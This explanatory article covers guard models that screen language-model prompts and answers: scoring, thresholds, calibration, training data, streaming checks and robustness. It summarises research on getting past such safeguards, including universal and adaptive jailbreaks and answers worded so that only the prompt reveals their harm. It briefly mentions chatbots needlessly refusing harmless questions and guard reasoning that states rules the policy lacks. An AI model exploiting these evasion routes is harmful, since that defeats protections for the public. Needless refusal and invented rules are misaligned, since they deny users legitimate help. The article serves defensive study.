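# Guard models that check the output of language models, and how well they withstand attack

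## What a guard model is and how its performance is measured

A guard model is an AI model that reads a user's prompt to a language model, the language model's answer, or both, and scores how likely the text is to break a content policy, which is a set of rules about what the system may produce. If the score is too high, the system withholds the answer. Engineers call such a scoring model a classifier, and the language model it checks is the protected model. Most guard models are themselves language models, often small ones, that developers have trained to return only a verdict. Large AI companies use them with their commercial chatbots. Meta, Google and Mistral have also published guard models that anyone can download and add to their own systems.

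The main attack that guard models face is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give an answer its safeguards should prevent. Experts disagree about how well guard models withstand people who write jailbreaks, partly because their measurements are hard to compare.

### The path of one request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that guards a language model with two classifiers. The input classifier reads only the prompt and can block it before the protected model writes anything. If the prompt passes, the output classifier reads only the answer and gives a new score with every token (a word or piece of a word). The system cuts the answer off once a score exceeds the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer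 together with the prompt because some answers look harmless on their own.

The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* describes how a recent guard model scores text. The operator writes a yes-or-no question in plain language, such as whether a text promotes violence. Shieldstral answers with one word, and the system converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score between zero and one. The operator must choose the threshold above which the system blocks the text.

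When the score exceeds the threshold, the user usually gets a stock refusal. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends that operators specify this fallback, the threshold and the categories of harm they check, because others cannot reproduce the filtering without these details. Some systems replace the answer instead of refusing. When the filters around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, flag a request, a less capable Claude model answers it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking what protein is triggered this switch, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

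### Why add a second model

Language models refuse many harmful requests even without a guard model. According to the Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, developers show the model thousands of requests that it should not answer and use reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, until it declines them and others like them. The article calls this method only partly effective. One reason is that the same network produces both the refusal and the harmful answer in response to the same prompt, so a prompt that manipulates the network can also disable the safeguard. With a guard model in place, an attacker must get the protected model to give the answer and also get the exchange scored as harmless by a second model, which has its own weights and a single task.

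Keeping the guard model separate from the language model also has practical advantages. When a new danger comes up, Sharma and colleagues can rewrite the rules from which they generate training examples and retrain the classifier without changing Claude. Shieldstral's operators can change the question while the system is running. A company that rents a language model it can neither retrain nor inspect can still use a guard model to check its output. These advantages all depend on the defender running the system. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are public, can run it without a guard model, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out.

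There is decent evidence that the second check helps. In Anthropic's own automated test, Claude refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, graded two 2024 Mistral models "Fair" on their own and "Good" when their output was moderated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems by attacking them, found almost no relation between a model's capability and its robustness in data from a public attack competition (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies credits the progress so far to companies' deliberate investment, including in separate classifiers.

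Keyword filters, which are older and much cruder than guard models, block any text that contains a listed word. They therefore block a historian writing about poison as well as someone planning to use it, and they let through threats in polite language. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) collects test items from seven public benchmarks that cover both kinds of error, including harmless prompts that sound alarming and hostile statements about a group that may contain no slur. A guard model at least has a chance of classifying these items correctly because it scores the whole text.

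Log review is another safeguard, but it finds misuse after the model has responded, whereas a guard model acts while the output can still be withheld. Companies search their records for suspicious patterns and ban the accounts behind them. According to The Spokesman-Review, this is how Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies. By then, Claude had already done work for the hackers.

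### Misses and false alarms

A guard model can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful exchange that it lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless exchange that it blocks. Take an invented test with 1,000 exchanges, of which 200 are harmful, and a threshold of 0.5:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (200)** | 170 | 30 misses |
| **Harmless (800)** | 40 false alarms | 760 |

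The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the guard model fails to block, here 30 of 200, or 15%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks, 40 of 800, or 5%. Hu writes them as conditional probabilities, Pr(no flag | harmful) and Pr(flag | benign), which shows that each has its own denominator. Many papers, including *Poly-Guard* (2025), report recall, which is one minus the miss rate (85% here), and F1, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (about 0.83). Precision is the share of blocked exchanges that are harmful, 170 of 210, or 81%.

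Now the operator moves the threshold. The guard model and its scores stay the same:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 (5%) | 120 (15%) | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 30 (15%) | 40 (5%) | 93.0% |
| 0.8 | 70 (35%) | 8 (1%) | 92.2% |

Lowering the threshold makes the guard model catch more harmful outputs but also wrongly flag more harmless ones. Raising it has the opposite effect. Only a better guard model can reduce both errors at once. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide to performance. As the last column shows, it hardly changes between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, while the number of harmful outputs missed more than doubles.

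The same thing happens with real models. Hu gave about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, to general-purpose language models acting as moderators. Google's Gemma-2-9B was right 82.7% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini 84.7%, but they made different kinds of errors, so accuracy alone would give an operator little basis for choosing between them. Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed under 8% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% of the harmless items and missed 25% of the harmful ones.

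Researchers partly avoid the problem of choosing a threshold by averaging performance over all possible thresholds. This average measures how well a guard model ranks exchanges from harmless to harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports it next to F1 at the conventional threshold of 0.5, and adds that the best threshold depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless traffic, which operators often do not know. Operators still have to run the model at one threshold, and 0.5 may not be equally strict for two guard models, since *Poly-Guard* found no clear evidence that such models' scores behave like true probabilities of harm.

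For a live service, the more useful figure is the refusal rate, the share of ordinary traffic that the safeguards block. Almost all of that traffic is harmless, so most refusals are false alarms. To make their comparisons fair, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold in several of their tests so that it would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and then counted how many attacks got through. The invented guard model above would fall far short of that standard, since even at its most lenient it blocks 1% of harmless exchanges.

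"Refusal rate" has a second meaning. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety ranking of language models, uses it to mean the share of *harmful* requests that a model refuses, so a high figure is good. The ranking combines this with the share of harmless requests that the model answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

### When somebody is trying to get through

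Attack success rate is the share of harmful test questions for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Unlike the miss rate, it measures the whole system. An attack fails if the protected model refuses or gives a useless answer, even if the guard model would have let the exchange pass.

Published attack success rates are hard to compare because they often count different things, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Some studies allow one try per question, while others allow hundreds and record a success if any of them works. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The same system can therefore look nearly safe or nearly defenceless depending on how many tries are allowed, which many papers leave vague.

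Then there is the judge, the person or (more often) program that decides whether an answer was harmful. What a study measures is

*measured rate = (real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (failures it mistakes for successes × (1 − true rate))*

where the first term in each bracket is a share. Suppose that attacks on a system really succeed half the time, and that the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures. It is right 80% of the time, and it reports a rate of 60%. With another system whose answers suit it differently, a judge that is also right 80% of the time can report 46% for the same true rate. The test questions can be faulty as well. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten that an earlier study had listed as forbidden political uses, and judged that answering them would clearly break the policy in just one case.

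A miss rate measured on a fixed set of prompts, however accurately, estimates only how often the guard model fails on average on harmful prompts like those in the set. An attacker instead searches for a kind of exchange on which the guard model fails, then keeps using it. A miss rate of 1% may be excellent for ordinary traffic, but it is very little help in predicting how long that search will take.

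Cunningham and colleagues tested guard models against both recorded and live attacks. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, a detector that needs very little compute had an attack success rate of roughly 1.4%, and a larger guard model did slightly better. They also used the larger model to make the final decision in a two-stage system and had people attack that system live. Unlike recorded attacks, these people could change their approach when an attempt failed. Participants in a bounty programme, which offered money for successful attacks, found no jailbreak that got the system to answer every test question in near-full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences of various kinds, not just guard models,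 most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### One bad answer and a universal jailbreak

For the gravest dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, Sharma and colleagues worry about universal jailbreaks rather than the single misses that often circulate as screenshots. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. They reason that a user without expert training would need this kind of help. The process has many steps, so one answer gets him almost nowhere. He also needs a reliable source, because he can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and detailed instructions, because general knowledge isn't enough for the practical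 work. A universal jailbreak would give him all of this, in effect a model with no safeguards.

Attack success rates can hide this difference. If 100 jailbreaks are each tried on the same eight questions and 160 of the 800 attempts succeed, the rate is 20%. Those successes might be scattered, one or two per jailbreak, or they might all come from 20 jailbreaks that each work on all eight questions. I would choose the system with scattered successes, and presumably so would anyone responsible for running one.

 

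Anthropic's later tests therefore count how many questions each jailbreak gets the model to answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave attackers eight questions about weapons of mass destruction and had a program grade each answer against a list of points that a full answer would contain. A jailbreak succeeds on a question if the answer scores at least half as high as an unguarded model's. A jailbreak that succeeds on more than five questions is a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that succeeds on all eight is universal. The UK AI Security Institute calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. The institute reports a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, while Cunningham and colleagues report none against their final design after about 1,700 hours of attacks. Both claims can be true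 because they concern different systems, attackers and criteria.

If every system can eventually be broken, it is more useful to measure how much work that takes. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system using a publicly known weakness. They needed over seven hours to break another, released six months later, for which they had to develop a new jailbreak. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it also depends on who is attacking. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort by what it would cost an attacker, in money, to jailbreak each model reliably.

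## How a guard model is trained and reaches a verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta turned an ordinary language model into a guard model, and many developers have since followed the same steps. They write a policy, label examples according to it, train a language model on the examples and read the verdict from the probability of the first word the model produces.

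An alternative at the time was to reuse tools built for moderating website comments. Those tools ran on small models and enforced a policy that only the vendor could change. They also treated user messages and chatbot replies the same way, although users mostly ask for information and chatbots supply it.

### Policy, examples and fine-tuning

Llama Guard's policy has six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Each has guidelines that define what counts as a violation, and these can be stricter than the category's name suggests. For instance, if a user hints that he wants to hurt himself, any answer that doesn't point him to health services is a violation, even if it is warm and supportive.

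Other developers use different lists of categories. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes Google's open guard models, includes a category for profanity. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes categories for copyright violations and for false claims about governments and public figures. Two guard models can therefore give different verdicts on the same text even when both work as their developers intended.

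To get training examples, Inan and colleagues took the opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. They replaced the original replies with new ones written by a Llama model, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, whose job is to attack the company's own models, then labelled each prompt and each answer as safe or unsafe and noted the category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, spread very unevenly across categories, with 3,915 prompts for criminal planning and 89 for self-harm.

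The next step is fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing language model on examples of a new task. Meta used the smallest version of Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, and went through the training examples about once on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Each example contains the policy, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the format of the verdict. The model learns to continue this text with "safe", or with "unsafe" and the code of the violated category. Changing a few words in the instruction switches the model from judging prompts to judging answers.

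A model that always saw the same six categories in training might well learn to ignore the policy it is given. Inan and colleagues therefore varied the policy between training examples. In some, they deleted categories that the conversation did not violate. In others, they deleted the violated category and changed the correct verdict to "safe". As a result, operators can replace the policy without retraining, at least to some extent. On a test set that OpenAI labelled under its own policy, Llama Guard scored 0.837 out of 1 with Meta's categories and 0.872 when given OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each.

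### From a word to a score

At every step, a language model computes a number for each token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. To score an exchange, the system looks at only two of these logits, those for "unsafe" and "safe", and converts them into a probability:

*p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))*

Suppose the logit is 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe". Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, the score is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. A system with a threshold of 0.8 blocks the exchange, and one with a threshold of 0.9 allows it. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 7 and 5 would give the same score, and equal logits always give 0.5.

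ShieldGemma asks about one type of harm at a time and expects "Yes" or "No". Its overall score is the highest score for any type. Google's formula also has two adjustable constants, T and α:

*p = (exp(L_yes / T) + α) / (exp(L_yes / T) + exp(L_no / T) + 2α)*

Here L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word, and T is the temperature, discussed below as a way to reduce overconfidence. The constant α matters when the model gives both words a low probability. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6% and "No" 0.2%, the simple formula produces a fairly confident score of 0.75, although other tokens hold over 99% of the probability. Setting α to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.51. Google set α to 0 and T to 1 in its published tests, which makes the formula the same as the simple one.

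### More labels, and machines to assign them

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added a third judgement to those on the prompt and the answer, which is whether the answer is a refusal. If a user asks how to kill a frozen process on his computer, one chatbot may explain how, while another may refuse because it mistakes the question for a violent one. Both answers are harmless, so a label for harm doesn't distinguish them. Developers need the extra label to measure how often their chatbot refuses needlessly. Rao and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2, which has no such label, was worse at detecting refusals than a simple search for typical refusal phrases.

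A guard model with separate labels for prompts and answers may still judge the prompt when it is meant to judge the answer. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had Llama Guard 3 judge blank answers, which are harmless whatever the prompt. The model gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless prompts and only 16% after harmful ones, so it was evidently still judging the prompt to a large extent.

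Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the operator's policy. Few existing examples had such a label, so the Qwen team had to create the labels themselves. They split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. This made one model in each pair strict and the other lenient, though the report is inconsistent about which mixture produces which. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and the team marked the examples on which the two models disagreed as controversial.

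An operator can treat the middle label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Which mode works better depends on the test set. On prompts from the public test set Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode. On OpenAI's test set, it had 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose mode, apparently because the people who labelled the two sets drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

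Training data has grown as well, from Llama Guard's 14,000 pairs to more than 1.19 million samples for Qwen3Guard. People can't label that many, so developers have looked for ways to rely on fewer human judgements. Google's team assembled about 134,000 texts, most of them written by its Gemini model, and sent only 15,000 to human raters. The team mostly picked texts that an older model was unsure about, because the new model learns most from these, and avoided near-duplicates. It then copied some examples and replaced one religion or ethnic group with another in the copies, so that the guard model would not learn to associate a particular group with harm.

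Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the labels for most of their 87,000 training items, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on a sample of 500. The verdicts matched for 92% of prompts and 95% of refusals, but for only 82% of judgements about whether an answer was harmful. A guard model that copied GPT-4 perfectly would therefore differ from the human annotators on almost one answer in five. People find this judgement difficult too, as the annotators of WildGuard's test set agreed with one another least often on whether an answer was harmful.

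The Qwen3Guard team labelled its training data by a vote among several Qwen models and checked the results against a small set labelled by people. The team also needed harmful answers to train on. Models with safety training rarely write any, so the team used models that had not yet gone through this training.

This automation can teach a guard model the wrong lesson, for example that certain phrases are dangerous in themselves. The Qwen team therefore paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that use almost the same words, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. Rao and colleagues also included harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so that the model would not treat an odd style alone as proof of harm.

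### Training from a constitution

The guard models above need existing prompts or a list of harmful topics to start from. For Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues instead start with a constitution, a written list of what the system should block and allow. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

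A language model that has not been trained to be harmless then writes prompts for every category in the constitution, along with both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. Sharma and colleagues then augment the data by turning each example into many variants with the same meaning. They translate and paraphrase the texts, change the surrounding instructions, and apply known jailbreak styles, sometimes several at once. Finally, they train the classifiers on these examples together with a pool of harmless conversations.

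Training with the list of allowed topics improved robustness by over 40% compared with training without it, even though both versions' training data included the same pool of ordinary conversations. For a classifier aimed at chemical weapons, the list covers the chemistry of cooking, batteries and medicines, and unrelated subjects such as gardening. It also includes crimes that don't involve chemistry, such as forging documents, because this classifier is not meant to flag them.

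Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch attacks, probably because it allows the operator to set a lower threshold for blocking. A classifier that has seen little harmless chemistry gives some of it high scores, so the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid too many false alarms, which lets more attacks through. When a classifier keeps blocking a harmless topic, developers can add that topic to the list and retrain.

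Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers built on a model not yet trained as a chatbot did better than those built on a finished assistant. The assistant's earlier training probably interfered by giving it a different standard of harm. It might, for example, classify any discussion of explosives as dangerous, while the constitution forbids only discussion connected with chemical weapons.

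The obvious weakness of synthetic data is that real attackers may write things the generating model never produced. Some evidence suggests that the classifiers generalize beyond their training examples. In the automated test, Claude with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, all of which used techniques or text changes that the team had left out of the augmentation. More synthetic data isn't always better, though. The team trained an early version on attacks generated by another model, but dropped this source from a later version because many of its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics.

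### Training a guard model or just prompting one

Instead of training a guard model, an operator could give a capable general-purpose model the policy and ask for a verdict. Inan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. It caught 95% of the harmful prompts in their test, while Llama Guard caught 86%. But only 72% of the prompts that GPT-4 flagged were harmful, compared with 88% for Llama Guard. GPT-4 was also poor at telling categories apart. Under 4% of the prompts it assigned to self-harm belonged there. Llama 2, the model Meta fine-tuned to make Llama Guard, could not do the task without fine-tuning because it did not reply in the required format.

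This comparison favours Llama Guard, because the same red team labelled both the test and the training examples. The results also depend on the task. Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard and GPT-4 on answers to harmless questions that sound alarming and to their harmful counterparts. They found WildGuard slightly better at recognising harmful answers and GPT-4 better at recognising refusals.

Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a classifier. They gave Sonnet instructions alone, asked it to reason first, or showed it 32 examples from the training data. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped the most jailbreaks, caused the smallest increase in refusals and cost the least to run. Adding more examples to the prompt made Sonnet more accurate, but each one also made every check longer. Fine-tuning looks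 like the better choice when the policy seldom changes and the developer can produce enough training examples.

### Policies supplied at run time

Many operators have neither training examples nor a settled policy. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for such cases. OpenAI fine-tuned them to apply whatever policy the operator supplies, rather than one fixed set of rules. They write out their reasoning before giving a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them when the subject is too subtle for small classifiers, developers lack examples, or a good explanation matters more than speed.

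OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports a test in which models applied several policies to each text and got credit only if they were right about all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46% of texts, compared with 33% for the general-purpose model it was made from. The strict scoring lowers these scores. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

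The other drawback is the amount of compute required. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute in some launches. To reduce this, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal reasoning model examines. Sometimes it runs this model while the user is already reading the answer, and steps in if the model flags the answer.

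Written reasoning is slow because a language model must run once for every token it writes, while a one-word verdict needs little more than a single run. *LPG* (2026) reports that guard models with written reasoning were more than ten times slower. By comparison, *RealGuard* (2026) measured 29 milliseconds per check for Llama Guard 3.

Several guard models from 2026 try to keep the benefits of reasoning without the delay. The model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives a quick verdict first and explains it only if the operator asks. The models in *LPG* and *RealGuard* reason in hidden numerical states, without turning each step into words. According to *RealGuard*, this takes 82 to 167 times fewer reasoning tokens. The model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) processes all its hidden reasoning in a single run and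 can turn it into readable text afterwards.

Such explanations are useful for checking a guard model only if they reflect how it reached the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' stated reasons can be inconsistent with their decisions or made up afterwards. It argues that developers should also test whether the reasons apply the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from them. OpenAI likewise warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard may contain rules not in the operator's policy. An explanation written after the verdict needs even more caution because it played no part in the decision.

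### When the score is too confident

A guard model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Liu and colleagues measured how far nine guard models fall short of this, using the expected calibration error. They sorted the verdicts into groups of similar confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

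*ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)*

Suppose a guard model gives 100 verdicts. In 80 of them its average confidence is 97%, but only 72 (90%) are correct. In the other 20 its average confidence is 70%, but only 12 (60%) are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the verdicts, which is 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.076, or 7.6%.

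All nine guard models did worse than this invented model. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for judging prompts and 11.4% for judging answers, and Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. Of the models they examined in detail, most gave the majority of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had a calibration error of 34.9%, so a guard model can classify exchanges well and still give misleading confidence scores.

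Overconfidence makes a threshold hard to set because almost all the scores fall near the two ends of the scale. If nearly every exchange scores below 0.01 or above 0.99, an operator who moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changes hardly any verdicts. He has to choose between values such as 0.99 and 0.999 to balance misses against false alarms. He also can't use the score to estimate how often he will be wrong. If he blocks a hundred exchanges that each score 0.97, he should expect three false alarms, but the real number might be fifteen.

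The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a constant T before the system computes the score. The table shows the effect of T = 4:

| Logit for "unsafe" minus logit for "safe" | Original score | Score with T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.91 |

The scores are now easier to tell apart, but their order is the same, so blocking everything above 0.76 after scaling stops exactly the same exchanges as blocking everything above 0.99 did before. Temperature scaling can therefore make the scores match the actual probability of harm more closely without making the guard model any better at recognising harm.

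Developers also need labelled examples to find the right T, preferably from the traffic that the guard model will check. Liu and colleagues chose T on one small test set and applied it to the others. This reduced Llama Guard's average error on answers from 22.7% to 19.4%, but increased the error of another model, MD-Judge, from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried a method that needs no labelled examples. They gave each guard model a blank message, checked which verdict it leaned towards, and corrected for that. This helped most models with prompts, but made WildGuard much worse.

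An operator with enough data to test thresholds directly can manage without well-calibrated scores. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while false alarms stayed below fixed limits. But an operator who uses the same guard model with a different language model may have to repeat the tests. When Liu and colleagues ran WildGuard on answers to jailbreaks from ten language models, its calibration error ranged from 9% to 37%, depending on the language model.

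## What the guard model sees and when it can stop an answer

The developer of a guarded system has to decide which text the guard model reads and when it reads it. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, a study of layered safeguards, write such a system as a function. Let *q* be the user's prompt, *m(q)* the protected model's answer, *f_q* a classifier that scores prompts and *f_r* a classifier that scores answers. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and each classifier has its own threshold, *t_q* or *t_r*. The user receives

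*p(q) = m(q) if f_q(q) < t_q and f_r(m(q)) < t_r; otherwise an empty text*

The system blocks an exchange if either classifier flags it. Suppose each classifier misses 10% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful exchanges get past both, and the system blocks about 2% of harmless ones. If they always make mistakes on the same exchanges, 10% of harmful exchanges still get through and the second classifier adds nothing. A second classifier helps most when it makes mistakes on different exchanges from the first, which depends a good deal on what each one reads.

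### Reading the prompt, the answer or both

An input classifier has to predict the answer from the prompt, though the protected model might have refused or answered harmlessly anyway. The makers of test sets disagree on how to label such prompts. Some accept a borderline prompt and trust the model to answer it safely, while others want it blocked. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that this may be why labels differ more between test sets for prompts than for answers. Operators' preferences can differ too, and Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a commercial filter that lets customers set its strictness separately for prompts and answers.

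An output classifier judges what the model wrote, but the answer alone may not show whether it is harmful. "Yes, but double the amount" is fine as advice about flour and dangerous as advice about sleeping pills. Attackers can exploit this by getting the model to answer in terms that only the prompt explains. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's earlier pair of separate classifiers was vulnerable to such attacks.

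Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier, *f_t(q, r)*, reads the prompt *q* together with *r*, the answer so far. It first scores the prompt alone, then rescores the exchange as the answer grows. This needed no special training, because their ordinary input classifier worked well. Human attackers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt against it as against the earlier pair of classifiers.

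The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than that pair because it checked the answers with a fairly large model instead of a smaller one. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model rather than the added context. The two systems also guarded different versions of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

| Classifier | What it reads | When it can block | Main weakness |
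|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Before the answer begins | Has to guess what the answer will be |
| Output | Answer | During or after the answer | Lacks the context that gives the answer its meaning |
| Exchange | Prompt and answer | Before, during or after the answer | The user's own words can sway the verdict |

McKenzie and colleagues chose output classifiers for their own system because of the weakness in the last row. A prompt that fools the input classifier might also fool an exchange classifier, since both read it directly. An output classifier reads only what the protected model writes, so the user can influence it only indirectly. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues left the prompt blank even for guard models designed to read both the prompt and the answer. In a test with blank answers by Liu and colleagues, the prompt largely decided Llama Guard 3's verdict, which gives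 the concern some support.

McKenzie and colleagues did not compare the two designs, however. Their choice of an output classifier suits their test questions, many of which were so plainly dangerous that any real answer would be recognisably harmful on its own. They expect live systems to use exchange classifiers for more ambiguous cases. Withholding the prompt did not make their output classifier safe, as an attack they developed later got past the whole system. On present evidence, an exchange classifier is the better single choice, at least where harm depends on context. An operator with money to spare could add an output classifier that never reads the prompt, hoping that it fails on different exchanges.

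Researchers grading an attack know the question the attacker originally wanted answered, and McKenzie and colleagues compare each answer with it, whatever wording the attacker ended up using. Even an exchange classifier gets only the final wording of that question and has to infer the original.

### Waiting for the whole answer or checking it on the way

In the formula, *m(q)* is a finished text, but most chatbots stream their answers, so users read the beginning while the model is still writing the end. A guard model that needs the complete answer can't give a verdict until the protected model has finished writing. If the answer is held back until then, and the protected model writes 50 tokens a second, the user looks at an empty screen for the 12 seconds it takes to write 600 tokens. According to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), the operator can either hold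 the answer back until the check is complete or display it at once and risk showing harmful text before the verdict arrives.

Commercial services offer compromises. By default, Amazon's Bedrock collects one or more chunks of the answer and checks them before the user gets them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). At 50 tokens a second, holding back 40 tokens would delay the text by less than a second. Microsoft has an asynchronous filter that runs while the text is being sent to the user. In *content streaming*, Microsoft promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation, at which point the stream stops. Those 1,000 characters are roughly 160 words, enough for a slur or a short list of instructions. An application can delete the text from the screen afterwards, but the user may already have read or copied it.

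Checking an answer repeatedly also takes more compute. Suppose a guard model designed for complete texts gets a 640-token answer in chunks of 32 tokens and rereads everything from the beginning each time. It makes 20 checks and reads 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 6,720 tokens, over ten times the length of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues avoid most of this extra compute by caching, or storing the computations for text the classifier has already read.

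### Why harmful answers are hard to label

A harmful answer usually begins with harmless words. If developers give every token the label of the finished answer, they train the guard model to treat openings such as "The" or "I" as dangerous whenever something harmful follows. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two answers that share a harmless beginning, only one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for the shared beginning towards 0.5. They changed the training loss so that a classifier receives almost no penalty for scoring such a beginning as harmless.

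Another solution is to mark where the harm starts. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduces a dataset of 29,000 exchanges with a label for each token. Its guard model learns from both these labels and the verdict on the complete answer. Labelling this precisely is difficult, and people often disagree about the exact word where the harm starts. *PGuard* (2026), a streaming guard model from Alibaba, instead learns from labels for whole segments of text, and only at positions near the end of each segment.

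When the Qwen team built the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, it automated the search for the point where an answer becomes harmful. For each token in a harmful answer, several language models continue the text from that point, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard classifies the continuations. The token becomes a candidate if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial. This test alone would place the boundary too early, because language models sometimes continue a harmless beginning with something harmful. A large Qwen model therefore also classifies the text up to that token, regardless of what might follow. The boundary is the first token that both tests flag, and everything after it gets the label of the full answer.

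Kavumba and colleagues think the guard model should consider what might follow. Their model, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be:

*V(q, beginning) = average harm score of the answers that could follow from this beginning*

Each of StreamGuard's training targets is the average score that a guard model gave to 16 continuations of an unfinished answer, four from each of four language models. If 12 of them scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. If an answer has named a weapon and announced a list of steps but not yet given any, the Qwen team's method would label it safe, while StreamGuard should already give it a high score. However, the targets depend on the models that write the continuations, and models that refuse too readily would make dangerous beginnings look safe.

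### Qwen3Guard's streaming version

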